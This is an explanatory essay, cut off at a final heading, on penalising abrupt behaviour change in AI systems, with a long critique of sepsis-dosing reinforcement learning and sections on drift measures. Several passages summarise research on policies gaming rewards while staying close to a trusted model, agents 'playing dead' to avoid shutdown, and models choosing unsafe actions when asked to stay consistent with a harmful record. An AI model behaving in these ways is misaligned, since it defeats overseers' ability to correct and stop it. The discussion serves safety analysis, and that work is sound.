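# Penalising abrupt behaviour change in deployed AI systems

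## What a penalty on abrupt change is and what it is meant to prevent

A change penalty is a term that a designer adds to an AI system's objective to penalise differences between the system's current output and a baseline, such as its previous output. The penalty grows with the difference, so the system changes course only when the gain exceeds the penalty. It is meant to prevent the harm that sudden shifts can cause, but it also slows the system's response when the situation really has changed.

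A household thermostat uses a simple version of a similar idea. According to Google's *Why your Nest thermostat temperature and your home temperature can be different*, a Nest thermostat set to 21°C turns the heating on when the room has cooled to about 20.5°C and off again at about 21.5°C. It also keeps minimum on-off times of five minutes for heat pumps and air conditioning, and three for furnaces and boilers. Without these rules, the heating would switch on and off frequently while the room stayed around 21°C, which can shorten the life of the equipment. The tradeoff is that the room is often half a degree off the set temperature.

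Driving assistants raise the same problem with more at stake. UN Regulation No 171, in the 2024 text on EUR-Lex, covers systems that help to steer a car and control its speed while the driver stays engaged. It requires manufacturers to avoid rapid fluctuation between the "stand-by" and "active" modes. It also caps sideways jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, at 5 m/s³ averaged over half a second. Such a cap is a rate limit, which forbids any move above a certain size in one step, whereas a change penalty allows a move of any size but penalises it.

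### The general form

At each step *t* the system picks the output *x<sub>t</sub>* that minimises

$$f_t(x_t) + \lambda \, d(x_t, b_t)$$

Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the task cost, the loss from the action itself. The baseline is *b<sub>t</sub>*, and *d* measures how far the output lies from it. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily change counts relative to task performance. The system ignores the baseline when λ is zero and rarely leaves it when λ is very large.

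Suppose the present course has a task loss of 5, an alternative has a task loss of 3, and the two are one unit apart. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the system switches to the alternative, because its total is 3 + 1 = 4, which is less than 5. If λ is 3, the alternative's total rises to 6 and the system stays on its present course.

That looks sensible for one step but can be badly wrong over many. If the alternative stays better by 2 at every step, and the baseline is always the previous output, a system that looks only one step ahead never moves. Its total loss over ten steps is 50, compared with 33 if it had moved once at the start. But if the two courses swap places at every step, always switching to the better one gives a loss of 6 per step, compared with an average of 4 for staying put. Whether a move is worth its penalty therefore depends on losses the system has not yet seen.

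*Smoothed Online Convex Optimization in High Dimensions via Online Balanced Descent* (Chen, Goel and Wierman, 2018) studies an abstract version of this problem. The learner sees the current cost function before acting, then incurs the task cost (which the paper calls the hitting cost) plus a switching cost equal to the distance between its new action and its last one. The problem is hard only because the learner doesn't know future cost functions. Theorists judge algorithms for it by competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's total cost to that of a planner who knew the future, or by regret, the difference between its total cost and that of a chosen comparison strategy.

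### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

Much of the relevant work comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more of it. The result is a policy: the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what the system observes to what it does. A policy often gives probabilities instead of a single action. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to each possible next word. Comparing two such policies means comparing two probability distributions, and the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, for which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the standard formula:

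$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain the divergence by imagining an observer who sees outputs from P but doesn't know whether they come from P or Q. The divergence is the amount of evidence for P over Q that the observer can expect to collect.

KL divergence differs from an ordinary distance in two ways. First, it depends on the direction of comparison. If an old model refuses 10% of some class of requests and a new one refuses 50%, the divergence of new from old is about 0.51, and of old from new about 0.37 (in natural logarithms). Second, a chain of small divergences can connect two policies whose divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example in which a trusted policy never takes a certain action, while a base model and a new policy both take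 it, say, 1% of the time. The new policy is identical to the base model, and the trusted policy's divergence from the base model is about 0.01. Yet the new policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action that the trusted policy never takes. So small divergences between successive versions do not bound the divergence between the last version and the first.

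In language-model training the penalty is common practice. The objective, as *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets it out, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This is the general form with the sign reversed. Reward replaces task cost, β is the penalty weight, and the baseline is a reference policy, which may be the policy before the latest update, the model before reinforcement learning began, or some other starting point. The penalty applies during training. It affects how the finished model behaves, but this objective does not penalise the deployed model for producing an output that differs from its last one.

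### Three places where behaviour changes

An AI system's behaviour can change between successive actions in one run, between answers to similar inputs, and between versions of the model. A penalty on one of these kinds of change may not affect the others.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalise two kinds of abrupt change in a controller for a quadrotor drone. Their training objective subtracts λ<sub>T</sub>L<sub>T</sub> and λ<sub>S</sub>L<sub>S</sub> from the usual measure of performance. L<sub>T</sub> is the distance between the policy's actions in the current state and the next state. L<sub>S</sub> is the distance between its actions in a state and in a slightly perturbed copy of that state. They expected the penalty on successive actions to be enough wherever the simulation matched reality, and added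 the penalty on similar states to protect the controller against sensor noise and differences between the simulated drone and the real one.

Both kinds of change have counterparts in software. An agent that drops one plan halfway through and starts another has changed its behaviour between successive actions. A chatbot that answers a question but refuses to answer it when it is reworded has changed its behaviour between similar inputs.

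Change between versions happens when a model is updated. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual arrangement, in which a deployed model does not learn from its users and stays fixed until the next update. Evaluators can therefore compare versions by testing before and after an update. If a model kept learning in use, change within a run would be harder to distinguish from change between versions, and it would no longer be obvious when to make the comparison.

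*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures discrete updates by the probability that version *t* + 1 gives a request a different outcome from version *t*. Outcomes are types such as answer, abstain, escalate or authorise an action. If 30 of 1,000 test requests change outcome, the value is 0.03. The measure misses any change in the content of an answer, because the outcome type is still "answer".

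A penalty on change between versions cannot replace a penalty on abrupt change from one step to the next, or vice versa. A new version identical to its predecessor scores zero on change between versions but repeats every jerky movement the old one made. Two versions can also each act smoothly from step to step yet respond quite differently to the same patient or road.

### Change that does harm and change that gives warning

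An abrupt change in a system's behaviour can itself cause harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) uses a penalty because a sudden jump in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can injure a patient with sepsis. Mysore and colleagues set out to fix drone motors that overheated because the control signal oscillated rapidly, and their smoother controller cut power consumption by almost 80%. Chen and colleagues point to data centres, where servers wear out from being moved into and out of deep power-saving states. Users can be affected too, because someone who has learned what an assistant will do with a given instruction has to learn again when it starts doing something else. These harms exist whether or not anyone includes them in an objective.

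In other cases the change is harmless in itself but matters as a sign of a fault, an attack, or aims that have shifted in training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that a model that passes its safety tests at release may behave differently a month later, because any change to its parameters can affect behaviour well away from the task that prompted it. Cohen and colleagues worry about a reward that differs, even rarely, from what the designers want. Training on such a reward can lead a policy into undesired behaviour, and a common countermeasure is to penalise it for moving away from a trusted policy. When the policy is already deployed, slowing the change also gives people time to notice it and step in.

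In these cases, the designer invents the penalty. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) describes a learning system that works through "options", courses of action that last several steps. The designer adds a penalty η for switching between options. In the equations, η acts as a margin, so a new option must beat the current one by more than η before switching is worthwhile.

I would not press the division too hard, since some hazards fall on both sides.

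A violent steering movement can throw a car off course and take away the time a driver needs to intervene. A designer worried about both dangers should set a separate penalty for each, because they have different implications for almost every later decision.

A data-centre operator can measure the weight λ by estimating how much one power cycle shortens a server's life and expressing that in the same units as the electricity saved. The sum in the formula is then the real loss, so a theorem that bounds the sum also bounds the loss. When the penalty is instead a surcharge that the designer adds to give people time to react, λ has no true value to measure. A theorem about the total then bounds a quantity that is partly the designer's invention and that leaves out the benefit of the extra time.

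Emergencies also show the difference between harm caused by an abrupt change and a penalty the designer adds for abruptness. Hard braking throws passengers forward even when it prevents a collision, so the system has to weigh the injuries braking may cause against those it may prevent. The designer can waive an added penalty, for instance on any move to a safe fallback such as stopping or handing over to a person.

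A penalty on abrupt change also needs a monitor. Slowing a faulty system by ten steps helps if the monitor raises the alarm within ten steps, but otherwise it only postpones the harm. The penalty also slows the repair of a fault as much as the fault itself. Unlike a motor, a trained system adapts to the penalty, because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward for the least measured change. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in theory, once some simple event occurs that has never occurred before, a policy can come close to maximal reward at a small KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted people.

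### How established the idea is

The components of a penalty on abrupt change are well established, but there does not seem to be a single agreed proposal for applying one to deployed AI systems. Separate fields have built their own versions, with different vocabulary and for different reasons.

| Field | Work | What counts as change | Baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Jia and colleagues | Jump in drug dose | Previous dose | Harm to the patient |
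| Robotics | Mysore and colleagues | Distance between control actions | Action in the neighbouring or a similar state | Overheating, power use, wear |
| Online optimisation | Chen and colleagues | Distance between actions | Previous action | Real cost of switching |
| Language-model training | *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* | KL divergence | Reference policy | Stable training |
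| Model updating | *RADE* | Share of requests with a new outcome | Previous version | Finding what to inspect |
| Alignment | Cohen and colleagues | KL divergence | Trusted policy, or a model of it | Preventing undesired behaviour |

*RADE* measures change and charges nothing for it, so only five of the six rows contain a penalty or switching cost at all.

The alignment row is the least settled. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, asks how much of the apparent good behaviour of language models comes from limits on policy change. Its short history of such limits includes Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015), which confines each update to policies within a set KL divergence of the current one, and Proximal Policy Optimization (2017), which clips the ratio between new and old action probabilities. Researchers adopted these limits largely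 to make training work better, and any safety benefit was a by-product. The thread also raises the doubt that KL penalties act mostly sentence by sentence, so that the text stays natural but may still describe a plan to cheat the reward. This doubt rests on intuition rather than experiment, but it identifies a real gap, because people care about changes in outcomes and the penalty measures changes in action probabilities.

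### The designer's decisions, in order

1. Name the hazard. The designer should be able to say who or what a sudden shift injures, or which fault it would reveal and who would act on the warning.

2. Choose the measure and the baseline. The measure should follow the hazard, whether that means dose, jerk or the share of changed outcomes. An overall score can hide the change that matters: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a shift that a single score would have missed because it lay in a few dimensions. A baseline that moves with the system lets through drift, a large total change made of steps that are each small.

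3. Set the form and the weight. A designer can charge for every unit of change, charge only above a threshold, or fix a budget and derive the weight from it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) takes the budget route for fine-tuning and gives high-risk examples a smaller allowance of KL divergence than low-risk ones. Tighter limits can cost performance. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that limiting how far a model's language may move during reinforcement learning also limits the highest expected reward it can reach.

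4. Decide where to enforce it. The charge can sit in the training objective, in the rule that selects each action at run time, or in the check that a new version must pass before release. A charge in training shapes habits but does not stop a particular jump in use.

5. Write the exceptions and the tests. The driving regulation on EUR-Lex keeps braking within what the driver and surrounding traffic can manage, unless safety requires more. Exceptions matter just as much when the past is the problem: in *History Anchors* (2026), four leading models with a record of harmful steps behind them chose no unsafe actions until one added sentence asked for consistency with that record, and then chose them in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The tests therefore have to cover two things, whether the penalty reduces the named harm and how long the system takes to change when it should.

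## Starting from a hazard: sudden changes in a recommended drug dose

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In severe cases blood pressure drops, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Nobody has settled which doses are best, so several research groups have trained reinforcement-learning systems on hospital records to recommend them. Jia and colleagues took one of these systems, measured how often its recommended dose jumped, and tried to eliminate the jumps through training.

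The concern was norepinephrine, a common vasopressor. Its half-life in the body is seconds or minutes, so a change of dose acts almost at once. Raising the dose rapidly can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and lowering it rapidly can make blood pressure collapse. Fluids have a half-life of hours, so sudden changes in them are less dangerous. The penalty therefore covers only vasopressors.

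### From the hazard to a requirement

The penalty appeared a year before the full hazard analysis behind it. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, began that analysis with how a hospital would use the system. A doctor chooses a dose, sees the system's recommendation and makes the final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant went through these steps using SHARD, a method in which analysts ask how each flow of information could be missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. They found six hazards for vasopressors. The patient might get no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, the wrong dose, a late dose, or a sudden change between consecutive doses. Sudden change needs its own entry because each of the two doses may be defensible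 by itself, so a check on single doses can miss it.

The team then worked backwards and listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Many, such as a kinked line, a failed pump or a nurse's miscalculation, have nothing to do with machine learning. Another is a doctor accepting a sharp change because the machine recommended it. Five come from how the engineers built the model: its inputs, reward, cost function, settings and training data. A change penalty addresses one of the 19 causes, the cost function.

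The team used these causes to write a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice", but didn't say how close. They also left most of the safety case, the structured argument that a regulator would read, for later work. They argued in detail only about sudden changes, although "no vasopressor" and "late vasopressor" are on the same list of hazards and a penalty on sudden rises could plausibly make both worse.

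### Where the jumps come from

Jia and colleagues trained the system on the records of 20,938 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive-care records, and tested it on 2,160 others. The system chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The median vasopressor doses at the five levels are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (mcg/kg/min). Clinicians usually regard anything above 0.5 as high. The largest one-step change is therefore 0.786 mcg/kg/min, between no vasopressor and the top level.

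A neural network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward to expect after taking that action in the patient's current state. The main reward is +15 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −15 otherwise. There are also smaller rewards along the way for improvements in organ function and lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply. The system recommends the action with the highest Q-value.

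Small changes in a patient's condition can produce large changes in the recommended dose. Suppose the network gives the zero dose a Q-value of 5.0 and the top dose 4.9. At the next step the patient is slightly worse and the two values swap. The recommended dose changes by 0.786, although each estimate moved by only 0.1. The reward does not favour a nearby dose over a distant one.

Jia and colleagues attribute the sudden dose changes to policies that use only the patient's current state. This is largely right, but their inputs include the vasopressors the patient has already received. The learnt policy therefore had some information about past treatment, but it was not trained to stay close to it.

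The learnt policy recommended at least one jump of 0.786 for 756 of the test patients (35%), while clinicians had made at least one for 57 (2.6%). The 2021 paper gives the clinicians' count as 60 for changes above 0.75, which should be the same jumps on this five-level scale. It doesn't explain the difference.

The problem also appears in a policy trained with a different algorithm, which chooses doses on a continuous scale rather than in coarse levels. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) reports dose changes above 0.75 at a rate of 21.00% for this policy and 2.45% for physicians. I would use these figures only to compare the policy with physicians. Only 7.44% of the policy's doses exceed 0.75, and each of those can be one end of at most two such changes, so the 21% must be a share of something other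 than all doses.

### The two alterations

Jia and colleagues first added the change in vasopressor dose since the previous step as an input to the network. A policy can't learn to avoid sudden dose changes without information about the previous dose. The network still needs the inputs that describe past treatment, because the change is zero both for a patient kept on no drug and for one kept at the top dose.

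Their second alteration was a new term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - 20,\ 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\ 0)$$

θ stands for the network's parameters. The first term makes the Q-values consistent with the recorded rewards, the second discourages extreme Q-values, and the third is the change penalty. *V*<sub>change</sub> is the recommended dose (the one with the highest Q-value) minus the dose at the previous step. The penalty is zero unless the change exceeds 0.75. Neither paper gives a value for λ<sub>2</sub>.

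With only five dose levels, the threshold of 0.75 penalises just one kind of move, from 0 to the top dose of 0.786. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it isn't penalised or counted as a jump in the results. A policy could therefore go from no drug to the top dose in two steps without penalty by stopping briefly at 0.04. Jia and colleagues plot each patient's largest change and describe the new recommendations as much smoother, but their 2021 table puts every change up to 0.75 in a single class, so the count of jumps doesn't show how many patients' largest change fell only from 0.786 to 0.746.

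#### Can the penalty teach the network anything?

The equation as printed has a more basic problem. Training adjusts θ in small steps, following the slope of the loss. But the penalty depends on θ only through which dose has the highest Q-value, and a small adjustment almost never changes which dose that is.

Suppose the previous dose was zero, and the network assigns a value of 5.2 to the top dose and 5.0 to the zero dose. The penalty is 0.036λ<sub>2</sub>. If training lowers 5.2 to 5.19, the top dose still has the higher value, so the penalty doesn't change. It stays the same until the two values cross, then drops abruptly to zero. The penalty's slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the crossing, where it is undefined, so ordinary gradient descent would get no guidance from this term, however large λ<sub>2</sub> was.

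The penalty may still have had an effect. Jia and colleagues describe it in words as penalising the network's output Q-values, so their code may do something that the equation leaves out. But copying the equation into a standard training program would probably change the reported loss without changing the policy.

A designer has several ways round this:

- Convert the Q-values into probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>* over the dose levels *v<sub>k</sub>*, and penalise the expected excess, Σ<sub>k</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* max(|*v<sub>k</sub>* − *v*<sub>prev</sub>| − 0.75, 0). Lowering the Q-value of a distant dose now lowers its probability, and the penalty with it, so there is a slope to follow.
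- Subtract the penalty from the reward. The network then learns that jumps lead to lower totals, including jumps that an action makes likely later on.
- Leave training alone and subtract the penalty from each Q-value when choosing the dose. In the example, λ would have to exceed about 5.6 before a penalty of 0.036λ outweighed the top dose's advantage of 0.2.

#### Which alteration did the work?

With both alterations, 170 of the 2,160 test patients (7.87%) had a jump. That is 77.5% fewer than under the unmodified policy, but still three times the clinicians' rate. Jia and colleagues judged this close enough to clinician practice to meet their requirement.

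The papers compare a policy that has neither alteration with one that has both, so the new input alone may explain the whole effect, and the problem with the gradient makes this plausible. They also don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the number of jumps varies by chance. The missing experiment, which would take little compute, is to train several times with the input alone and several times with the penalty alone.

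### What the smoother policy gave up

| | Clinicians | Learnt policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test patients with a jump of 0.786 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy recommends vasopressors much less often than the unmodified one. This may explain some of the fall in jumps, since a policy that uses less of the drug has fewer occasions to start or stop it. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because drug use fell by 37% while the number of patients with jumps fell by 77.5%.

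The estimated value is the expected total discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. For the two learnt policies, Jia and colleagues fitted a model of how patients respond to treatment and used it to calculate the value. For clinicians, they averaged the rewards of the recorded treatment. They stress that the modified policy still scores higher than the clinicians, but its estimated advantage is 0.91, compared with 3.74 for the unmodified policy. On these numbers, the modification removed about three-quarters of the estimated benefit.

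I don't think that figure should count for much. The paper gives no margin of error, and the estimate is weakest for large dose changes, because clinicians seldom made them and the records hold little evidence of what happens afterwards. If these jumps are as harmful as the hazard analysis assumes, the fitted model may overestimate the benefit of the policy that makes them most often, and the true loss from smoothing would be smaller.

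The 2021 paper leaves out the values. Its safety case uses the reduction in sudden dose changes as evidence and doesn't mention any drawbacks the reduction may have had. Neither paper measures how long the modified policy takes to reach an adequate dose when a patient's blood pressure collapses, though a doctor would probably ask about that first.

### What hospital records cannot show

No patient received a dose from either policy. The test replays records in which clinicians chose the treatment and checks what the policy would have recommended at each point. If the policy had chosen the doses, the first one would have changed the patient's blood pressure, and the later states would have been different. For the 170 patients with jumps, the policy would have recommended a jump at some point during the treatment clinicians chose.

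The result also depends on which earlier dose the test uses for comparison. Suppose a clinician gives no vasopressor all day while the policy recommends 0.786 at every step. The policy's recommendation never changes, but each time it is a jump from the dose the patient received. The papers don't make clear which comparison produced the counts. For a system that only advises, the comparison relevant to harm is with the dose the patient received.

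Jia and colleagues also report that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, which they take as evidence that both policies are sound. This evidence is weak because clinicians gave no vasopressor 85% of the time. A match will therefore often mean that the recommended and actual doses were both zero, and patients who need no vasopressor tend to be less ill. The unmodified policy also passes this test, even though its recommended doses change suddenly.

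The measure's time steps may also be too long. Jia and colleagues refer to the AI Clinician, a dosing system from Imperial College London, for how they processed the data. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) reports that this procedure divides time into four-hour blocks. If the same blocks apply here, the measure is a poor fit for a drug that acts within minutes. A gradual increase over four hours could appear in the data as a sudden jump, while a dangerous ten-minute spike might not appear at all. The stop at 0.04 that avoids the penalty would also last four hours. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that steps of one or two hours gave the best overall performance and stability, though they didn't look at jumps. Shorter steps would capture the hazard better, but the threshold would need resetting, because a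 change of 0.75 in one hour is much faster than the same change in four.

Some of the clinicians' own jumps may have been appropriate, because a patient can deteriorate quickly and starting too cautiously also has risks. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that in patients with very low blood pressure, starting doses of 0.025 or 0.05 seemed too small to reach the target pressure within an hour, while 0.1 raised pressure further and faster. It doesn't recommend starting at 0.786, but several increases within one block could add up to a large recorded change. The clinicians' 2.6% is therefore not an error rate, and a policy that never jumped wouldn't necessarily be safer than the clinicians.

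A simulator would at least let the policy's own doses affect the patient. Choudhary and colleagues built one from MIMIC-III in which random treatment gives a survival rate of 78%, against 88% for the best possible policy. They warn against drawing medical conclusions from it, and it is particularly unsuited to testing a change penalty because the patient's next state depends only on the current state and dose. An abrupt dose change therefore does no harm in itself unless the state includes the previous dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more promising simulator, which models the delay between a vasopressor dose and its effect on blood pressure. Its reward penalises high doses rather than changes in dose, but a designer could add a change penalty and see how it affects the simulated patient.

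Jia and colleagues present their analysis as a step to take before a pilot study and a randomised trial, neither of which they had run.

### Penalising dangerous situations instead

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, went back to the AI Clinician with a different kind of penalty. They defined four dangerous combinations of patient and treatment:

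- very low blood pressure, no vasopressor and little or no fluid
- high blood pressure and the maximum vasopressor dose
- low blood pressure, signs of too little fluid in the circulation, and no fluid given
- normal blood pressure, signs of too much fluid, and the maximum fluid dose

Each sudden change in the recommended dose reduced the reward by 30 points, a penalty chosen by trial and error. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the gradient problem doesn't arise.

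None of the four compares a dose with the one before it. A policy could switch between zero and the maximum vasopressor dose at every step without breaking either vasopressor rule, provided blood pressure stayed in the middle range. The change penalty, however, does not penalise a policy that leaves a patient with collapsing blood pressure on no drug, because the dose never changes. A system that has to avoid both dangers therefore needs both penalties.

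Clinicians made one of the four dangerous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, the original AI Clinician at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929. Retraining with the penalty had a modest effect, cutting the original system's dangerous choices by just under 6%. Festor and colleagues emphasise the 12% reduction relative to clinicians, but the original system had already achieved about half of that without the penalty.

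The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Festor and colleagues point out that some fall was expected, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one didn't. The drop therefore combines any real loss of performance with the effect of the penalties. Jia and colleagues put their penalty in the loss and left the reward unchanged, which makes their before-and-after comparison easier to interpret, though it has other weaknesses.

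Festor and colleagues also think it likely that the doctors they used as a comparison made some of the "unsafe" choices knowingly. A patient with bleeding around the brain, for instance, may need unusually high blood pressure. The records also include some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had decided not to treat. A penalty learnt from such data can punish a correct decision because nobody recorded the reason for it.

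University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes the next step, which was to put the system in a simulated intensive-care unit and watch how clinicians responded to it. This is a useful test for a sudden-change hazard because a jump in the recommended dose can harm a patient only if a doctor accepts it.

### Newer ways to limit dose changes

Some recent dosing systems limit dose changes by restricting the policy's options. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a version that chooses a change from the current norepinephrine dose, such as −0.1, −0.05, 0, +0.05 or +0.1, and has the current dose among its inputs. With this rate limit, there is no penalty weight to tune and no gradient to worry about, because the policy cannot choose a larger change. But going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes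 at least four steps, however ill the patient is.

Zou and colleagues' system also decides whether to give a second drug, vasopressin, which it can switch on or off at any step. Clinicians gave vasopressin 38.8% of the time. The policy gave it 12.4% of the time when norepinephrine changes were capped at 0.1, and 97.3% of the time when they were capped at 0.2. The two versions also differed slightly in another training setting, so the cap may not be the only cause. Still, a designer who limits one output should check how the others change.

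Fang and colleagues object to cutting off doses at a fixed threshold, because patients differ in what they can tolerate. They instead infer the limits from how doctors treated patients, taking each patient's history into account. They report that this reduced both excessive doses and sudden changes to zero. Limits inferred this way should suit individual patients better than a single number would, but they also reflect the doctors' habits, including any failure to change a dose sharply when they should have.

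In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep the policy close to combinations of patient state and treatment that appear in the records. This rules out sudden dose changes only if the state includes enough dosing history to make them look unusual. They report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality compared with clinicians, again from retrospective data. An effect that large would be extraordinary in a trial, and I would want trial evidence before believing it.

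Whether a limit on dose changes should exempt stopping the drug depends on the drug. In *Insulin4RL* (2026), the policy can do nothing, stop the infusion, or change its rate by 0.5 to 5 units an hour in either direction. Stopping is exempt from the 5-unit limit, which makes sense when a patient's blood sugar is falling dangerously low. The same exemption for norepinephrine would permit one of the jumps that Jia and colleagues set out to prevent, because stopping a high dose at once can make blood pressure collapse.

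## Choosing what counts as a change and what to compare it with

The sepsis penalty used a measure that doctors already understood, the difference between two doses of one drug. Most AI systems have no such ready-made measure. An assistant that writes emails, books travel and edits code produces text and commands, so its designer has to decide which differences between them count and how much weight to give each. The designer also has to decide what to compare each output with, and a bad comparison can be worse than having no penalty.

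### Four measures and what they miss

When outputs are physical quantities, such as doses or steering angles, the simplest measure of change is the distance between them. This works if equal changes do roughly equal harm, but often they don't. For example, raising norepinephrine from 0 to 0.1 mcg/kg/min starts a treatment, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adjusts one. If a controller has several outputs, such as steering and braking, the sum of their changes depends on the units, so the designer has to scale each change by the harm it can do before adding them.

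Counting switches suits choices with no natural distance between them, such as approving, refusing or escalating a request, but it gives every switch the same weight. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show a similar problem with one of the penalties they study, which applies when a simulated agent can no longer return to a baseline state. Any irreversible action makes return impossible, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner, where it would stay for good, drew the same maximum penalty as pushing it aside, so the agent chose the corner because that route was shorter. Similarly, if a system will be penalised for one switch anyway, a switch count gives it no reason to pick a milder one.

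Counts also include noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found self-disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0% within a single version. If 30 of 1,000 requests change outcome after an update, the designer should first find out how many would have changed without the update.

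For policies that give probabilities, the main alternative to KL divergence is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It runs from 0 to 1, and the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, so the total change across a series of policies is easy to bound. Its serious weakness as a safety limit is that even a limit of 0.01 lets a policy give 1% probability to an action that the baseline would never take. Under a finite KL limit, that action stays impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions whose probability rises are the ones that maximise the reward, even when the baseline is a perfectly trustworthy policy. If the reward is wrong, those actions may be harmful.

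KL divergence is weaker at protecting behaviour that should continue than at catching new behaviour. Suppose a model hands 5% of cases over to a person. If it stops and treats those cases like the rest, its divergence from the old model is only 0.051 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it instead started taking, 5% of the time, an action that previously had a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 0.49 nats. The old model's divergence from the one that stopped handing over cases is infinite, so a designer who wants to keep a safeguard should measure divergence in both directions.

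Neither of these measures accounts for meaning. Two sentences that differ only in wording count as different outcomes, and dropping "not" adds no more to the measured change than swapping in an equally improbable synonym. To compare meanings, designers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measure the distance or angle between embeddings.

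A drift detector's accuracy depends heavily on its reference texts. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a detector for coding assistants, compares each user prompt with a small set of reference texts about behaviour. Its accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.92 over four stages of design, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice of reference texts mattered more than the choice of embedding model. Because the detector compares users' prompts, it can detect drift only as far as those prompts reveal it.

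A small distance in meaning does not guarantee a small difference in safety either. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) examines whether an agent that reliably shuts down will still do so in a slightly different environment. Agents that come close to maximising a known reward usually will. If every near-optimal policy shuts down within *N* steps on average, then policies that are near enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar environment do so within *N* + 1.

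The exception is what they call "playing dead", where the new environment contains a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change of this kind can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does. Embeddings are badly suited to catching such cases because they place similar-looking things close together.

### What an average conceals

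Whatever the measure, someone has to combine its values over many inputs, and the usual way is to average them. Suppose an update leaves a model unchanged except on one input in 100,000. There it now always takes an action that previously had a probability of one in a million. On that input the divergence is

$$\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8 \text{ nats}$$

The average over all inputs is about 0.00014. An update that made harmless wording changes everywhere could easily score a hundred times higher. But if the new action is deleting a customer's backup, a system that handles a million requests a day will delete about ten backups a day.

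The obvious correction is to limit the largest divergence on any input the system might observe, which is how Cohen and colleagues define their KL constraint. This solves the problem in theory, but nobody can compute that maximum for a model that accepts arbitrary text.

Random testing is a poor substitute. A test set of 10,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of including an affected one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 inputs. Testing where the hazard lies takes far fewer tests. If deletion requests make up one in 1,000 inputs and include all the affected ones, then one deletion request in 100 is affected, and 300 tests give the same 95% chance. A designer should report the worst result from these tests alongside the average.

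### The previous output or a fixed reference

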